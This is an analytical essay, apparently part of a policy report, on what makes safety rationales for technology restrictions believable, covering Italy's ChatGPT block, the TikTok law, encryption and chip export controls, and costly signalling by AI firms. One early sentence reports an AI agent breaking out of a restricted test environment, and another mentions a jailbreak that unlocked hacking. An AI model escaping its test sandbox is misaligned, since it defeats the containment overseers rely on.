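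Independent evidence supports his first objection in part. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated that open-weight models of constant perplexity improved 52 per cent as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov calls far from given, capping perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress, and a company that proposed such a cap would be giving up less than it seemed to.

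The companies have taken some steps against their own commercial interests. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki as writing that publishing OpenAI's figures would give competitors a clearer picture of its position. Constantin reports that in September, after an AI agent broke out of a restricted test environment, OpenAI paused work on its strongest models "at a real competitive cost". Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks. These steps are better evidence of sincerity than essays, although outsiders have only the companies' word for how long the delays lasted and what else might have caused them. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to its internal systems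 and data, which would let them check a claimed delay against the training records.

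## Blocks aimed at ordinary users: ChatGPT in Italy and TikTok in the United States

Two other blocks are better documented than the Fable shutdown, and they show how ordinary people behaved when a government took away something they used every day. In spring 2023, OpenAI closed ChatGPT to users in Italy for four weeks because of an order from the country's data protection authority. In January 2025, a US law took TikTok, a video app with 170 million American users, offline for about half a day.

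The Italian order bound OpenAI, and the American law threatened app stores and hosting companies, but neither put any duty on users. In the earlier inequality, the penalty for a user was therefore zero, so behaviour depended on how much people wanted the service, how hard the block was to evade, and how much they respected the rule.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of strangers' conversations. Ten days later the authority, known as the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, list its four grounds:

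- OpenAI did not tell people that it was collecting their data.
- It had no proper legal basis for using personal data to train its models.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people.
- Nothing checked users' ages, so children under 13 could receive unsuitable answers.

OpenAI immediately complied with the Italian order by blocking users there itself, though it disputed the order's legal basis. Sam Altman wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government but that he believed OpenAI was following all privacy laws (The Decoder, 2023).

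Italian critics mostly doubted the remedy or the urgency. Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, called the order disproportionate. In a post to the mailing list of a Turin internet research centre, Antonio (2023) complained that the order gave no reason why the matter could not wait, and guessed that the leak of 20 March was the real cause. The terms of ChatGPT's return fit that guess in one respect, since none dealt with the security of conversations. But OpenAI had already fixed the fault, and a leak can draw a regulator's attention to other real problems.

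The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions, seven of which OpenAI had to meet by 30 April. It had to publish a notice explaining how it used personal data and show it to Italian users. It had to let people object to the use of their data, and correct or delete false statements about themselves. It could no longer claim that its contract with users entitled it to train on their data. It also had to ask users' ages, though a child could initially pass this check by entering a false age. The other two conditions, due after the reopening, were a plan for proper age checks and a publicity campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

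ChatGPT came back on 28 April. The Garante's conditions for lifting the block closely matched its stated grounds, and it lifted the block when OpenAI met them, as a regulator with a sincere rationale would. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for failing to run the publicity campaign after the service resumed.

In March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the fine, holding that the case should have moved to Dublin once Ireland's regulator formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, three weeks after the Italian proceedings began. Two legal scholars argue in *Establish, Then Escape?* that this reasoning is unpersuasive and leaves a gap in enforcement. The decision was about which regulator had the power to act, so it is not evidence that the privacy concerns were invented.

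Regulators in Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened investigations but did not copy Italy's block. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that none of them issued a final decision about ChatGPT's launch. According to the paper, the Italian block had more effect than the fine, because within weeks OpenAI changed a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

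### What Italian programmers did

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the block as a natural experiment. Programmers in Italy lost ChatGPT overnight while those in neighbouring countries did not, so a change that appeared only in Italy was probably due to the block. The economists used data from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, because it records the time of every action.

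Kreitmeir and Raschky's first paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), got most of the attention. It compared about 1,800 Italian users with 6,400 in Austria and France, and reported that Italian output fell by around half in the first two working days. That figure rests on a narrow measure, the chance that a user published a finished version of a program on a given day, which fell by 1.2 percentage points from 2.4 per cent. The fall appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation, and three broader measures of activity showed no significant change. With that many comparisons, one striking result can easily occur by chance.

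The paper's replacement, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), found a much smaller effect. It covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison group, and compared the four working days before the block with the four after it. Overall output did not change significantly, and the margin of error excludes a fall of more than about 4 per cent on the main measure. Less experienced users were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two days. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving novices code with faults they could not recognise, or perhaps just distracting them.

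*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) looked at a longer period, from eight weeks before the four-week block to four weeks after it. Among 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal, losing ChatGPT cut Italians' productivity by 6.4 per cent and their use of new programming languages by 8.4 per cent. Novices lost the most productivity, which is hard to reconcile with the other study's finding that they briefly did better. The studies cover different periods, and neither team knew which developers had been using ChatGPT.

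### Looking for a way round

Kreitmeir and Raschky also measured evasion of the block in both papers. People usually evaded it with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country, but some used Tor, a free network that hides where a connection comes from. The economists compared Italy with a weighted mix of other EU countries chosen to resemble it before the block.

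| Measure | Change in Italy |
|---|---|
| Google searches about VPNs, first working day | up 52 points |
| Google searches about VPNs, average over the working week | up 21 points |
| Users of Tor's unlisted entry points | up about 9 per cent |
| Users of ordinary Tor | no clear change |

Google reports searches on a scale relative to the busiest moment in the period, so 52 points does not mean that half of Italians, or half of ChatGPT's Italian users, looked for a VPN. The economists had no data on VPN use. Searches fell back over the following days, which could mean that people had found a VPN or given up. The rise in use of unlisted Tor entry points is better evidence of evasion, since these are harder for websites to block, but Tor is a specialist tool.

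The 6.4 per cent loss over four weeks suggests that many programmers did not get round the block, since it should have had little effect on their work if most had done so easily. Yet they were better equipped to do it than almost anyone. Some could not do it at work, because many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on company machines. Employees faced no penalty from the Garante for evading the block, but they might lose their jobs for breaking company rules. Others may have made do with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology and stayed available.

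This evidence doesn't show people's motives, and nobody surveyed those who searched. A programmer who agreed with the Garante about privacy but had a deadline would type the same search as one who put the whole affair down to officials' vanity.

### TikTok: a law with two reasons

TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, operates in China, where the law can require it to help the intelligence services. Donald Trump tried to ban the app by executive order in 2020, but federal judges blocked him. The Biden administration then spent two years negotiating safeguards with ByteDance and decided that its offer was inadequate. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that gave ByteDance 270 days to sell TikTok and would bar American companies from distributing or hosting the app if it didn't.

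The government gave two security reasons. China could collect sensitive data on 170 million Americans, and it could secretly adjust which videos they saw. The second reason was much harder to defend in court, because the First Amendment strongly disfavours laws that target what people say or hear. It also fed suspicion. Soon after the law passed, Senator Mitt Romney linked its support in Congress to the number of TikTok posts about Palestinians. People who thought Congress wanted to silence a point of view took this as an admission. But the campaign against TikTok began more than three years before the war in Gaza.

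The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), two days before the deadline. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied, then asked how strictly to review the law. Courts strike down almost every law that targets speech for its content, but they uphold a law with an aim unrelated to content if the aim is important and the law does not restrict much more speech than necessary. Protecting data is unrelated to what people say on TikTok, so the justices applied the easier test and found that the law met it.

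TikTok argued that the other reason was suspect, and that a law with one permissible motive and one suspect motive should face the stricter test. The justices declined to settle the rule for such laws and found that Congress would have passed this one for the data reason alone. They noted that the House committee's report focused overwhelmingly on data, that no legislator seemed to have disputed the data risk, and that the votes were lopsided (352 to 65 in the House, 79 to 18 in the Senate). American courts ask much the same question in retaliation cases, where they consider whether the permissible reason alone would have led to the same decision. A column in the ABA Journal criticized the Court for saying it need not decide how to treat mixed reasons and then effectively deciding it.

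The appeals court had accepted both reasons. Justice Neil Gorsuch was glad that the Supreme Court had not endorsed the second. Pixel Envy's *U.S. Supreme Court Upholds Law Banning TikTok if It Is Not Sold* quotes him as writing, "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'" He was also pleased that his colleagues had not considered classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not see.

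The Court's method works for a judge, who needs only one sufficient and lawful reason. It can do little to persuade a user who believes the other reason moved Congress, because Congress could have welcomed the side effect even if it would have acted without it.

### What Americans thought

Public support for a TikTok ban fell from 50 per cent in March 2023 to 38 per cent that October and 32 per cent in summer 2024, according to the Pew figures in eMarketer's *Support for US TikTok ban wanes*. Two-thirds of that fall came before Congress passed the law and before Trump announced in March 2024 that he now opposed a ban. Pew Research Center's *Fewer Americans now support TikTok ban* (2025) reports that 34 per cent supported a ban, 32 per cent opposed it and 33 per cent were unsure, in a survey of 5,123 adults that ended on 2 March 2025.

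The share of adults who called TikTok a threat to national security also fell, from 59 per cent in May 2023 to 49 per cent in early 2025. It dropped from 70 to 54 per cent among Republicans and from 53 to 46 per cent among Democrats. At least 15 per cent of adults in 2025 must have seen a threat without supporting a ban, so their doubt was about the remedy.

Pew asked opponents for their major reasons:

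- 74 per cent said a ban would restrict free speech.
- 63 per cent said TikTok gives people information and entertainment.
- 61 per cent said there was not enough evidence that TikTok is a threat.
- 48 per cent said a ban would hurt people who earn a living on the app.

The third answer is the closest to disbelief in the stated rationale and amounts to about a fifth of all adults, but it is still a judgement about evidence. Pew did not ask whether people thought Congress had a hidden motive, so the free-speech answer covers both those who suspected that censorship was the aim and those who only thought it would be the result.

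Supporters mostly gave the government's own reasons. About 83 per cent cited the safety of users' data, the argument that won in court, and 75 per cent cited Chinese ownership.

### The shutdown and the move to RedNote

TikTok shut down its US service on the night of 18 January 2025. The Biden administration had said that it would leave enforcement to Trump, who was to take office on the 20th, and the White House called TikTok's threat to close a stunt. TikTok answered that its suppliers needed firmer assurances. The suppliers had reason to want them, since the law allowed fines of up to $5,000 per user, or about $850 billion for 170 million people. But the message shown to users praised Trump for promising to help, so the shutdown also helped TikTok politically. Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025) remarks that TikTok was back the next day, before many users had missed it.

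Searches for VPNs jumped that night, as they had in Italy. Many users found that a VPN did not help, because TikTok had also blocked accounts created in the United States.

In the week before the deadline, people calling themselves "TikTok refugees" joined Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network known in English as RedNote, and it rose to the top of Apple's American download chart. Reuters reported that it gained more than 700,000 new users in two days. Many joked that they were handing their data directly to Beijing, or posted farewells to their imaginary Chinese spies.

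The move to RedNote is the best evidence in either case that disbelief itself changed what people did. Users who only wanted short videos could have opened Instagram or YouTube, which most already had. RedNote was harder to use, since much of it was in Chinese, and by the government's own argument it was a greater risk, because the company was Chinese and had no American arm to hold the data. People chose it partly in protest, as activists did when they printed encryption code on T-shirts in the 1990s, though the RedNote users risked nothing.

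But those 700,000 people were about 0.4 per cent of TikTok's American users, and even several times as many would be a small minority. Some came out of curiosity, and the craze faded after TikTok returned.

### Five delays and a sale

On his first day in office, Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. The statute allowed one extension of up to 90 days, and only if the president certified to Congress that a sale was making progress. Trump made no such certification, and extended the pause in April, June and twice in September. His attorney general now cited national security as a reason to keep TikTok running, writing to the companies involved that they had broken no law because an abrupt shutdown would interfere with the president's duties in national security and foreign affairs.

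Trump's other conduct did not suggest alarm about TikTok. He had said that the app helped him with young voters, he suggested lowering tariffs on China in return for a deal, and in August 2025 the White House opened an account on the app.

Congress considered a foreign power's hold on the data of 170 million people urgent enough for a 270-day deadline, but for a year after the deadline the government acted as though it was not. By the end of 2025, anyone who had doubted the danger in 2024 had better grounds for doubt. The delays still have a reasonable defence, since Congress wanted a sale more than a ban and a buyer needs time. The president who shelved the law also had not written its rationale, which came from Congress.

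It is unclear whether the delays changed many minds. In Pew's 2025 survey, taken after the first delay but before the other four, support for a ban was about the same as it had been the previous summer.

Apple and Google took the law more seriously than the president did, keeping TikTok out of their app stores for nearly four weeks, until they had written assurances from the attorney general. They were clearly concerned about the fines but showed no evident opinion about Chinese espionage.

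The sale closed in January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX each took 15 per cent of a new American company, other new investors took 5 per cent, and affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors took about 30 per cent. ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent, just under the 20 per cent at which the law treats a company as foreign-controlled. It also licensed its recommendation system to the new company, which was to retrain it on American data. The law forbids any continuing cooperation on such a system after a sale, but it lets the president decide whether a sale qualifies, and Trump had decided that this one did.

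Suspicion continued under the new owners. Oracle's co-founder, Larry Ellison, is an ally of Trump, and within days users were complaining that TikTok was hiding videos critical of the administration. The company blamed a power failure at a data centre. According to figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower, reported by CNBC, Americans were deleting the app at about two and a half times the usual rate, but the number using it hardly changed.

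### Disbelief, habit and ease

Two earlier studies from China, both cited by Kreitmeir and Raschky, help to separate the motives for getting around a block. People went to some trouble to recover a service they already used, but made very little effort to reach one they had never had. Sudden censorship of Instagram led its users to take up tools for getting past the country's internet controls. Chen and Yang gave such tools to randomly chosen Chinese internet users, but access alone did not make them seek out uncensored news. They did so only when the researchers also encouraged them.

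A third study they cite, by Golovchenko, examined Ukraine's 2017 ban on the Russian social network VKontakte. Users could legally and fairly easily get around the ban, but activity on the site fell sharply. It fell at least as much among people with strong ties to Russia, who had the most reason to reject the government's rationale, so convenience seems to have mattered more than politics in whether people kept using the site.

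*Between Regulation and Accessibility* (2025) reports interviews with Chinese university students for whom ChatGPT is blocked. Some had classmates who bought access through intermediaries on social media, and worried about privacy and whether the service was genuine. All had used Chinese chatbots instead and said their friends' choices influenced theirs. A good local substitute gives people a reason not to evade a block, regardless of what they think of the censor.

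This evidence suggests that ordinary users evade blocks mostly out of habit, and do so less when it takes more effort. Disbelief in the stated rationale is probably the deciding reason for a small group who want to be seen defying the rule, as on RedNote. It may also ease other users' qualms about evasion, but few are likely to have had any, since neither block imposed obligations on users.

Regularly using an app can also make people doubt that it is dangerous. In Pew's 2025 survey, 12 per cent of TikTok users supported a ban, compared with 45 per cent of non-users. Among opponents of a ban, 67 per cent of users and 51 per cent of non-users thought the evidence of a threat was too weak. Users may know the app better, or they may not want to believe that something they enjoy is dangerous. A survey taken after a block would therefore find that people who got around it distrusted the government's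 reasons, even if distrust had not led any of them to do so.

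## What made a safety rationale believable or not

People doubted the official reason for every restriction in the table below, some on better grounds than others.

| Case | Stated reason | Suspected reason | Strongest evidence against the stated reason | Who disbelieved | Compliance, circumvention and buy-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US encryption export controls, 1991–2000 | Keeping foreign messages readable | Keeping encryption weak at home | No analysis behind the 40-bit limit; the FBI wanted access at home too | Software firms, programmers, civil libertarians | Firms obeyed; programmers got PGP abroad; most allies kept looser rules |
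| Clipper chip, 1993–96 | Strong encryption that police could still tap | A later ban on everything else | FBI files saying the scheme needed to cover all products | Nearly everyone who commented | Almost nobody bought it; Blaze showed how to dodge the escrow; the OECD declined to recommend escrow |
| Simon and Speck, 2014–18 | Good ciphers for small devices | A back door | The NSA would not explain its design, soon after Dual_EC | Delegates from allied countries | ISO dropped the main proposal but accepted the ciphers for tags |
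| Chip controls on China, from 2022 | China's military | Holding back a rival; later, bargaining | The H20 ban, lifted during trade talks | Beijing, Nvidia, ASML | Large firms kept to the letter; smugglers moved at least $1 billion of chips in three months; the Dutch and Japanese joined |
| Pentagon label on Anthropic, 2026 | Sabotage of military software | Punishment for speech, or leverage | A justification written after the announcement | Judge Lin, retired officers, rivals' staff | Agencies obeyed within days; some customers went further than the law required |
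| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | A jailbreak that unlocked hacking | Hostility to Anthropic | A reported remark that cutting off Americans was the goal | Security specialists, think tanks | Anthropic complied within hours; customers had no way round; Europeans talked of independence |
| Limits set by AI companies, from 2019 | Misuse of powerful models | Publicity, or rules that hurt rivals | Others soon matched the withheld models | Academics, competitors, David Sacks | Students copied GPT-2; a small group got into Mythos |
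| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Privacy and children | Overreaction to a leak | No stated reason for the urgency | Some politicians and internet users | OpenAI complied at once; VPN searches jumped; other regulators investigated but did not block |
| TikTok, 2024–26 | Chinese access to data, and manipulation | Silencing opinions | Five delays in enforcement | About a fifth of adults doubted the evidence | App stores complied; some users moved to RedNote |

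### Where disbelief changed behaviour

How much people disbelieved a rationale is a poor guide to how much they disobeyed the rule, mainly because large firms obeyed almost everything. Netscape, Nvidia, ASML, OpenAI, Anthropic, Apple and Google all followed rules that they disputed or whose rationale they showed no sign of believing. Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their stores for weeks after the president had told his officials not to enforce the law. The main exception is the Super Micro co-founder whom prosecutors accuse of diverting servers to China, and money would be enough to explain his alleged conduct.

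The firms expressed their doubts in other ways. Nvidia designed chips just inside the limits, Anthropic sued, and software companies obeyed encryption rules while lobbying against them for years. That lobbying probably did more to end the rules than all the programmers who broke them, although the companies would have complained about lost sales even if they had fully trusted the NSA.

Disbelief mattered most where people and governments could refuse without penalty. Nobody had to buy a Clipper phone, countries were free to vote against Simon and Speck, and a group of governments was free not to recommend key escrow. Disbelief also mattered among a few people determined to make a point, such as the programmers who printed encryption code on T-shirts. Otherwise, whether people evaded a restriction depended on how profitable and easy it was. Smugglers could make large sums on each server, and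 a VPN took minutes to install. Nobody could get around the Fable order because the model ran only on computers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled.

Other countries' support for a restriction does not closely follow belief in its safety rationale either. The Dutch government restricted ASML's machines although ASML's chief executive thought the American motive was increasingly economic. Washington had leverage over machines with American parts. In the Fable case, many Europeans accepted that the danger was real and still concluded they could not rely on American suppliers.

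All of these restrictions were controversial, so they left many lawsuits, leaked memos and polls. Rules whose rationale everybody believed leave few such records. The cases can therefore show that people obey rules whose rationale they disbelieve, but not how often disbelief affects the outcome. The sample is also narrow, since all but one of the rule-makers were American.

### Costly signals

A rule-maker that wants people to believe its reason can do something that would be too damaging for an insincere one. *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies this idea to AI. It defines costly signals as statements or actions that harm the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it fails to make good on them.

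Suppose people give a rule-maker a 50 per cent chance of being sincere. Suppose also that 80 per cent of sincere rule-makers would take a certain action, but only 20 per cent of insincere ones would. Out of 50 sincere and 50 insincere rule-makers, 40 sincere and 10 insincere ones would take it, so anyone who sees the action should be 80 per cent confident that the rule-maker is sincere. All 100 would issue a press release about public safety, so seeing one should leave confidence at 50 per cent.

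The same act raises belief less when the rule-maker has a bad reputation. If belief starts at 10 per cent, the act raises it only to 31. If a rule-maker could easily have acted this way and didn't, belief should fall from 50 per cent to 20.

The likelihood that an official is sincere also affects how strongly people should believe in the danger. In the earlier example, the official's warning raised belief in the danger from 50 per cent to 90 if the official was sincere, and left it at 50 if the official would have given the warning anyway. If the official has a 50 per cent chance of being sincere, the warning should raise belief to 64 per cent. If the costly act has already raised that chance to 80 per cent, the warning should raise belief to 78.

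Imbrie, Daniels and Toner describe four kinds of costly signal:

| Kind | When the sender pays | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | Publicly promising to test models |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever happens next | Building test facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever happens | Checking AI systems year after year |
| Reducible costs | At once, but it can recover the cost by keeping its word | Investing in models that people can interpret |

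Their report also credits Anthropic with sending a costly signal by holding back its first Claude model until another company had released something comparable. Toner was then on the board of OpenAI, Anthropic's rival, which makes the praise more credible.

The four-way scheme comes from the political scientist Kai Quek, who also tested it. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) found that the first three kinds of cost made a sender more credible only when they were high. When they were low, they worked no better than no cost at all. Reducible costs helped even when they were low. The experiments tested how states show resolve, not honesty, but they suggest that small sacrifices often add no credibility. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 cost it almost nothing, so it is the sort of signal that should persuade nobody.

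Even an expensive restriction can fail to convince. The 2022 chip controls cost American companies a great deal of business, yet Beijing never accepted the military rationale. This may be partly because people believe threats more readily than reassurance. In the survey experiment in *Quick on the Draw*, Americans took the mobilisation of a small part of another country's army as real evidence of hostility, but did not see the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory. If Chinese officials reason the same way, they would take an export ban as convincing evidence of ill will and give little weight to promises that its purpose is narrow.

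### Releasing evidence

Publishing the evidence for a safety rationale can make it more believable if the publication is complete. In *Classified or Coverup?*, Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues (2016) recruited about 2,500 people online and told them about TWA Flight 800, which exploded near New York in 1996. Investigators blamed the fuel tank, but a popular theory blamed a US Navy missile. One group then read three government documents that supported the official account. A second group read the same documents with black boxes added over blank space to make them look redacted. A control group read recipes.

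Belief in the conspiracy, measured on a six-point scale, averaged 2.60 among controls, 2.32 among readers of the plain documents and 2.52 among readers of the documents with boxes. The boxes hid nothing, but they reduced the documents' effect by about 70 per cent, and the remaining effect was too small to distinguish from zero. A second experiment gave the same pattern. Nyhan and colleagues doubted that the lack of an explanation for the boxes caused the reduction.

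Even the plain documents had only a modest effect, and nobody had to obey anything. But the result suggests that a partial release, like that of the US government's AI testing framework, may gain officials very little.

Openness in general does even less to build trust than specific documents do. In *Latent transparency and trust in government*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin (2020) told some Americans about their rights under the Freedom of Information Act or about open government data, expecting this to raise trust in government agencies. Trust mostly stayed the same or fell slightly. Across 49 pooled studies of transparency, the average effect on trust was 0.13, which is positive but small.

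When the evidence has to stay secret, outsiders with security clearances can read it on the public's behalf, as the National Research Council's committee did in 1996. That committee settled the factual question unusually well, but nobody measured whether its report increased public trust. After reading the evidence, its members still recommended looser rules.

Better evidence comes from nuclear inspections. Governments often know about another state's secret facility but keep quiet to protect their spies. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) argues that an international body can solve this problem if it can keep a secret. It reports that after the International Atomic Energy Agency became better at protecting intelligence, member states shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. This is one of the few results about behaviour instead of opinion,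 but it comes from a small number of countries, and many other things influence whether a government builds a bomb. It also shows that secrecy helped governments persuade inspectors, who are easier to reach than the public.

### Matching the rule to the danger

Judges and specialists quickly noticed when a rule went further than the danger it was meant to address. Judge Lin could not see why a risk to weapons meant the Federal Housing Finance Agency should stop using Claude, and security experts could not see why a jailbreak justified cutting off Canadians. By contrast, Italy's Garante asked OpenAI to fix the faults it had complained about and lifted the block once OpenAI had done so. It faced much less suspicion about its motives.

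Ordinary people seem to care less about a rule's reach. *Public acceptance of privacy-encroaching policies to address the COVID-19 pandemic* (Lewandowsky, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) reports two surveys about phone tracking, carried out in Britain in March and April 2020. Some respondents read about a voluntary app, and others about compulsory tracking that the government could use to fine and arrest people who broke lockdown. About 70 per cent accepted the voluntary version and just over 60 per cent the compulsory one, and in the first survey the difference was not statistically significant. The German companion study, *Psychological factors shaping public responses to COVID-19 digital contact tracing technologies*, also found that the harshness of the scheme made little difference.

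Those answers date from a spring when people were frightened and few doubted the danger. A narrow rule may matter more to people who are already suspicious. Still, the cases and surveys suggest that narrow drafting persuades mainly courts, experts and foreign officials, who are often the people who matter for AI rules.

### Trading the rule away, and playing favourites

The H20 reversal hurt the credibility of the chip controls' rationale more than any argument from Beijing did. Suppose that 20 per cent of sincere rule-makers would lift a security rule in return for something unrelated, and 60 per cent of insincere ones would. If people were 80 per cent sure that a rule-maker was sincere, one such deal would lower their confidence to 57 per cent.

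Other bargains do less harm to a safety rationale's credibility, because the concession concerns the danger itself. The Garante in effect let ChatGPT return in exchange for privacy measures, and Lutnick restored Fable in return for better safeguards and reports of malicious activity. Even the magnets that Washington got for the H20 had military uses, whereas a cut of the revenue has nothing to do with the Chinese army.

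The appeal of the AI Overwatch Act is that a restriction written into law is harder to trade away. But a law doesn't guarantee that the restriction will be enforced, since Congress put the TikTok deadline into law and the president ignored it for a year while he negotiated.

Treating friends and rivals alike is difficult. The Fable order angered allies by treating all foreigners the same, while the three-tier chip rule ranked countries and angered the allies in the second tier. Allies could reasonably ask for a published test that applies to everyone, so that Poland could see why it had failed and what would change the result. The strongest evidence of sincerity in the Fable affair was also consistent treatment, since officials asked OpenAI, a company they got on with, to hold back a model too.

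Who makes an accusation also affects whether people believe it. Chaudoin and Lim (2025), in *Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States*, surveyed 6,742 people in India, South Africa, Turkey and Indonesia about Russian war crimes in Ukraine. Some read that the United States had accused Russia, some that the International Criminal Court had, and a control group read neither. The American accusation lowered belief that Russia was guilty, support for sanctions and trust in the United States. The court's accusation mostly had small positive effects, many too small to be sure of, and raised trust in the court.

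An accusation of war crimes differs from a warning about AI, but if the result carries over, an American official whose safety warning is badly received in these countries makes the next warning harder to believe. Chaudoin and Lim advise governments in that position to work through international organisations.

### Open technical design

Openness has worked best in encryption, where the public AES competition let people use a cipher without trusting anyone involved. A good cipher remains secure when an enemy knows everything about it except the key, so its designers can publish it without weakening it. Publishing hacking tests for AI models, however, can spoil them.

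Monitoring hardware is closer to a cipher. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways for rival states to check each other's large-scale AI work:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

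One proposal is for both sides to vet open-source designs for chip features and monitoring devices. The same source suggests that checking how buyers use their chips could replace bans on whole countries, which would let American firms sell more while still keeping chips from military projects. Vetted designs could have answered the Chinese regulator's worry about back doors in the H20, if that worry was the real reason for discouraging purchases.

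No existing verification hardware would withstand a determined cheat. Baker and colleagues expect that states can get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a government might spend billions of dollars on cheating. Whistleblowers and interviews need no new technology, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

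### Independent testing

People prefer outside testers to almost any other remedy, according to the polls described earlier. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites another poll in which Americans preferred independent experts to both government testers and the companies. Independent endorsements can also offset the harm done by political ones. In an October 2020 experiment reported in *Endorsements vs. information*, Donald Trump's endorsement of a Covid vaccine cut Americans' intention to get vaccinated by 9 points, while an endorsement by Anthony Fauci, a government scientist, raised it by 5.5. The harm from Trump's endorsement disappeared among people who also saw Fauci's.

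*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) draws on research in other fields, which found that employees tended to work better when they expected an audit.

Companies' control over the testers is a bigger problem. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies largely decide what outsiders assess, who does it, who pays and what the public learns. Developers have restricted evaluators' access and given them very little time. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with privileges like those of employees, and arguments about publishing the findings soon followed. Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they have an interest in more and better-funded evaluation,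 but their description of who holds the power is hard to dispute.

Much depends on the contract between developer and evaluator. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out a range of options. Under one, the developer gets a limited time to correct errors and request redactions, while the evaluator keeps control of the report. Under another, the developer can block the findings entirely, as long as the public learns that an assessment took place and when. A sceptic would learn almost nothing from the second arrangement, and might reasonably assume the worst if a report were blocked.

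State laws also differ on whether they require outside checks. Kalkar and colleagues describe a California law of September 2026 that lets organisations earn official status as verifiers but does not require any company to hire one. Illinois will require annual independent audits of the largest developers from 2028.

Testing is also better at showing danger than safety, because a tester who fails to get a model to break into a network may have missed something. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of current tests, argues that regulators routinely treat them as more conclusive than they are. These limits matter less for restricting a model than for releasing it, because the case for restriction rests on showing that the model is dangerous. Within a month, Britain's AI Security Institute supported Anthropic's claim that Mythos was an unusually capable hacker and then undercut the idea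 that it was unique by testing GPT-5.5.

### Expiry dates

In the British phone-tracking surveys, a promise to delete the data after six months raised acceptance of every version of the scheme. But Lewandowsky and colleagues asked about the promise only when people had already rejected the scheme, so the answers could only raise acceptance. Trust in the government predicted acceptance far better than anything else they measured, which suggests that a deletion date reassures mainly people who expect the government to keep to it.

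People can also approve of a measure in a survey without adopting it. In the Australian companion study, *The acceptability and uptake of smartphone tracking for COVID-19 in Australia*, between 62 and 70 per cent found the tracking schemes acceptable, but only 44 per cent had downloaded the government's actual app.

These cases offer little evidence that a deadline alone makes a safety rationale more believable. TikTok's deadline moved five times. An expiry date helps if officials must present fresh evidence to someone who can refuse to renew the rule. Commerce's order on Fable had no end date, and Lutnick kept the right to bring the controls back. A rule's effects can also outlast it. Servers still offered export-grade encryption 15 years after the law changed.

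### Secrets, emergencies and imitation

Officials are right that some evidence, such as a working jailbreak, is too sensitive to publish. Cleared reviewers should examine that evidence and, without revealing it, report whether it supports the rule. As with the testing framework, the procedure should still be public.

An emergency is a better excuse for acting before explaining than for staying silent afterwards. The Garante gave four grounds on the day it blocked ChatGPT, and 12 days later it published its conditions for lifting the block. Commerce did not publish its reasons for the Fable order in the 18 days it was in force. In *Factors Associated With US Adults’ Likelihood of Accepting COVID-19 Vaccination*, people were more hesitant about a vaccine with emergency authorisation. An official who has to hurry will probably start with less trust, and so has more reason to explain quickly.

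The most serious objection is that a rule-maker with a pretext can copy all of these forms. It can choose friendly reviewers, renew an expiring rule automatically and publish a thick report. If sincere and insincere rule-makers are equally likely to do something, doing it is no evidence of sincerity. The Pentagon's memorandum on Anthropic looked like a risk assessment, but the government wrote it after announcing the decision. The Clinton administration let outside experts examine Clipper's cipher, and they correctly found nothing wrong with it, but the public's main objection was to the key escrow.

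Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask the harder question of how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. If the potential gains are large enough, an aggressive government would do almost anything to look restrained until it had the AI, then break its promise. They add that a government's intentions can change with its personnel, so even an honest signal may give rivals little evidence about the next administration. The chip controls are a milder example. Whatever the Biden administration proved by giving up sales in 2022, it could not bind the administration that allowed H200 sales three years later.

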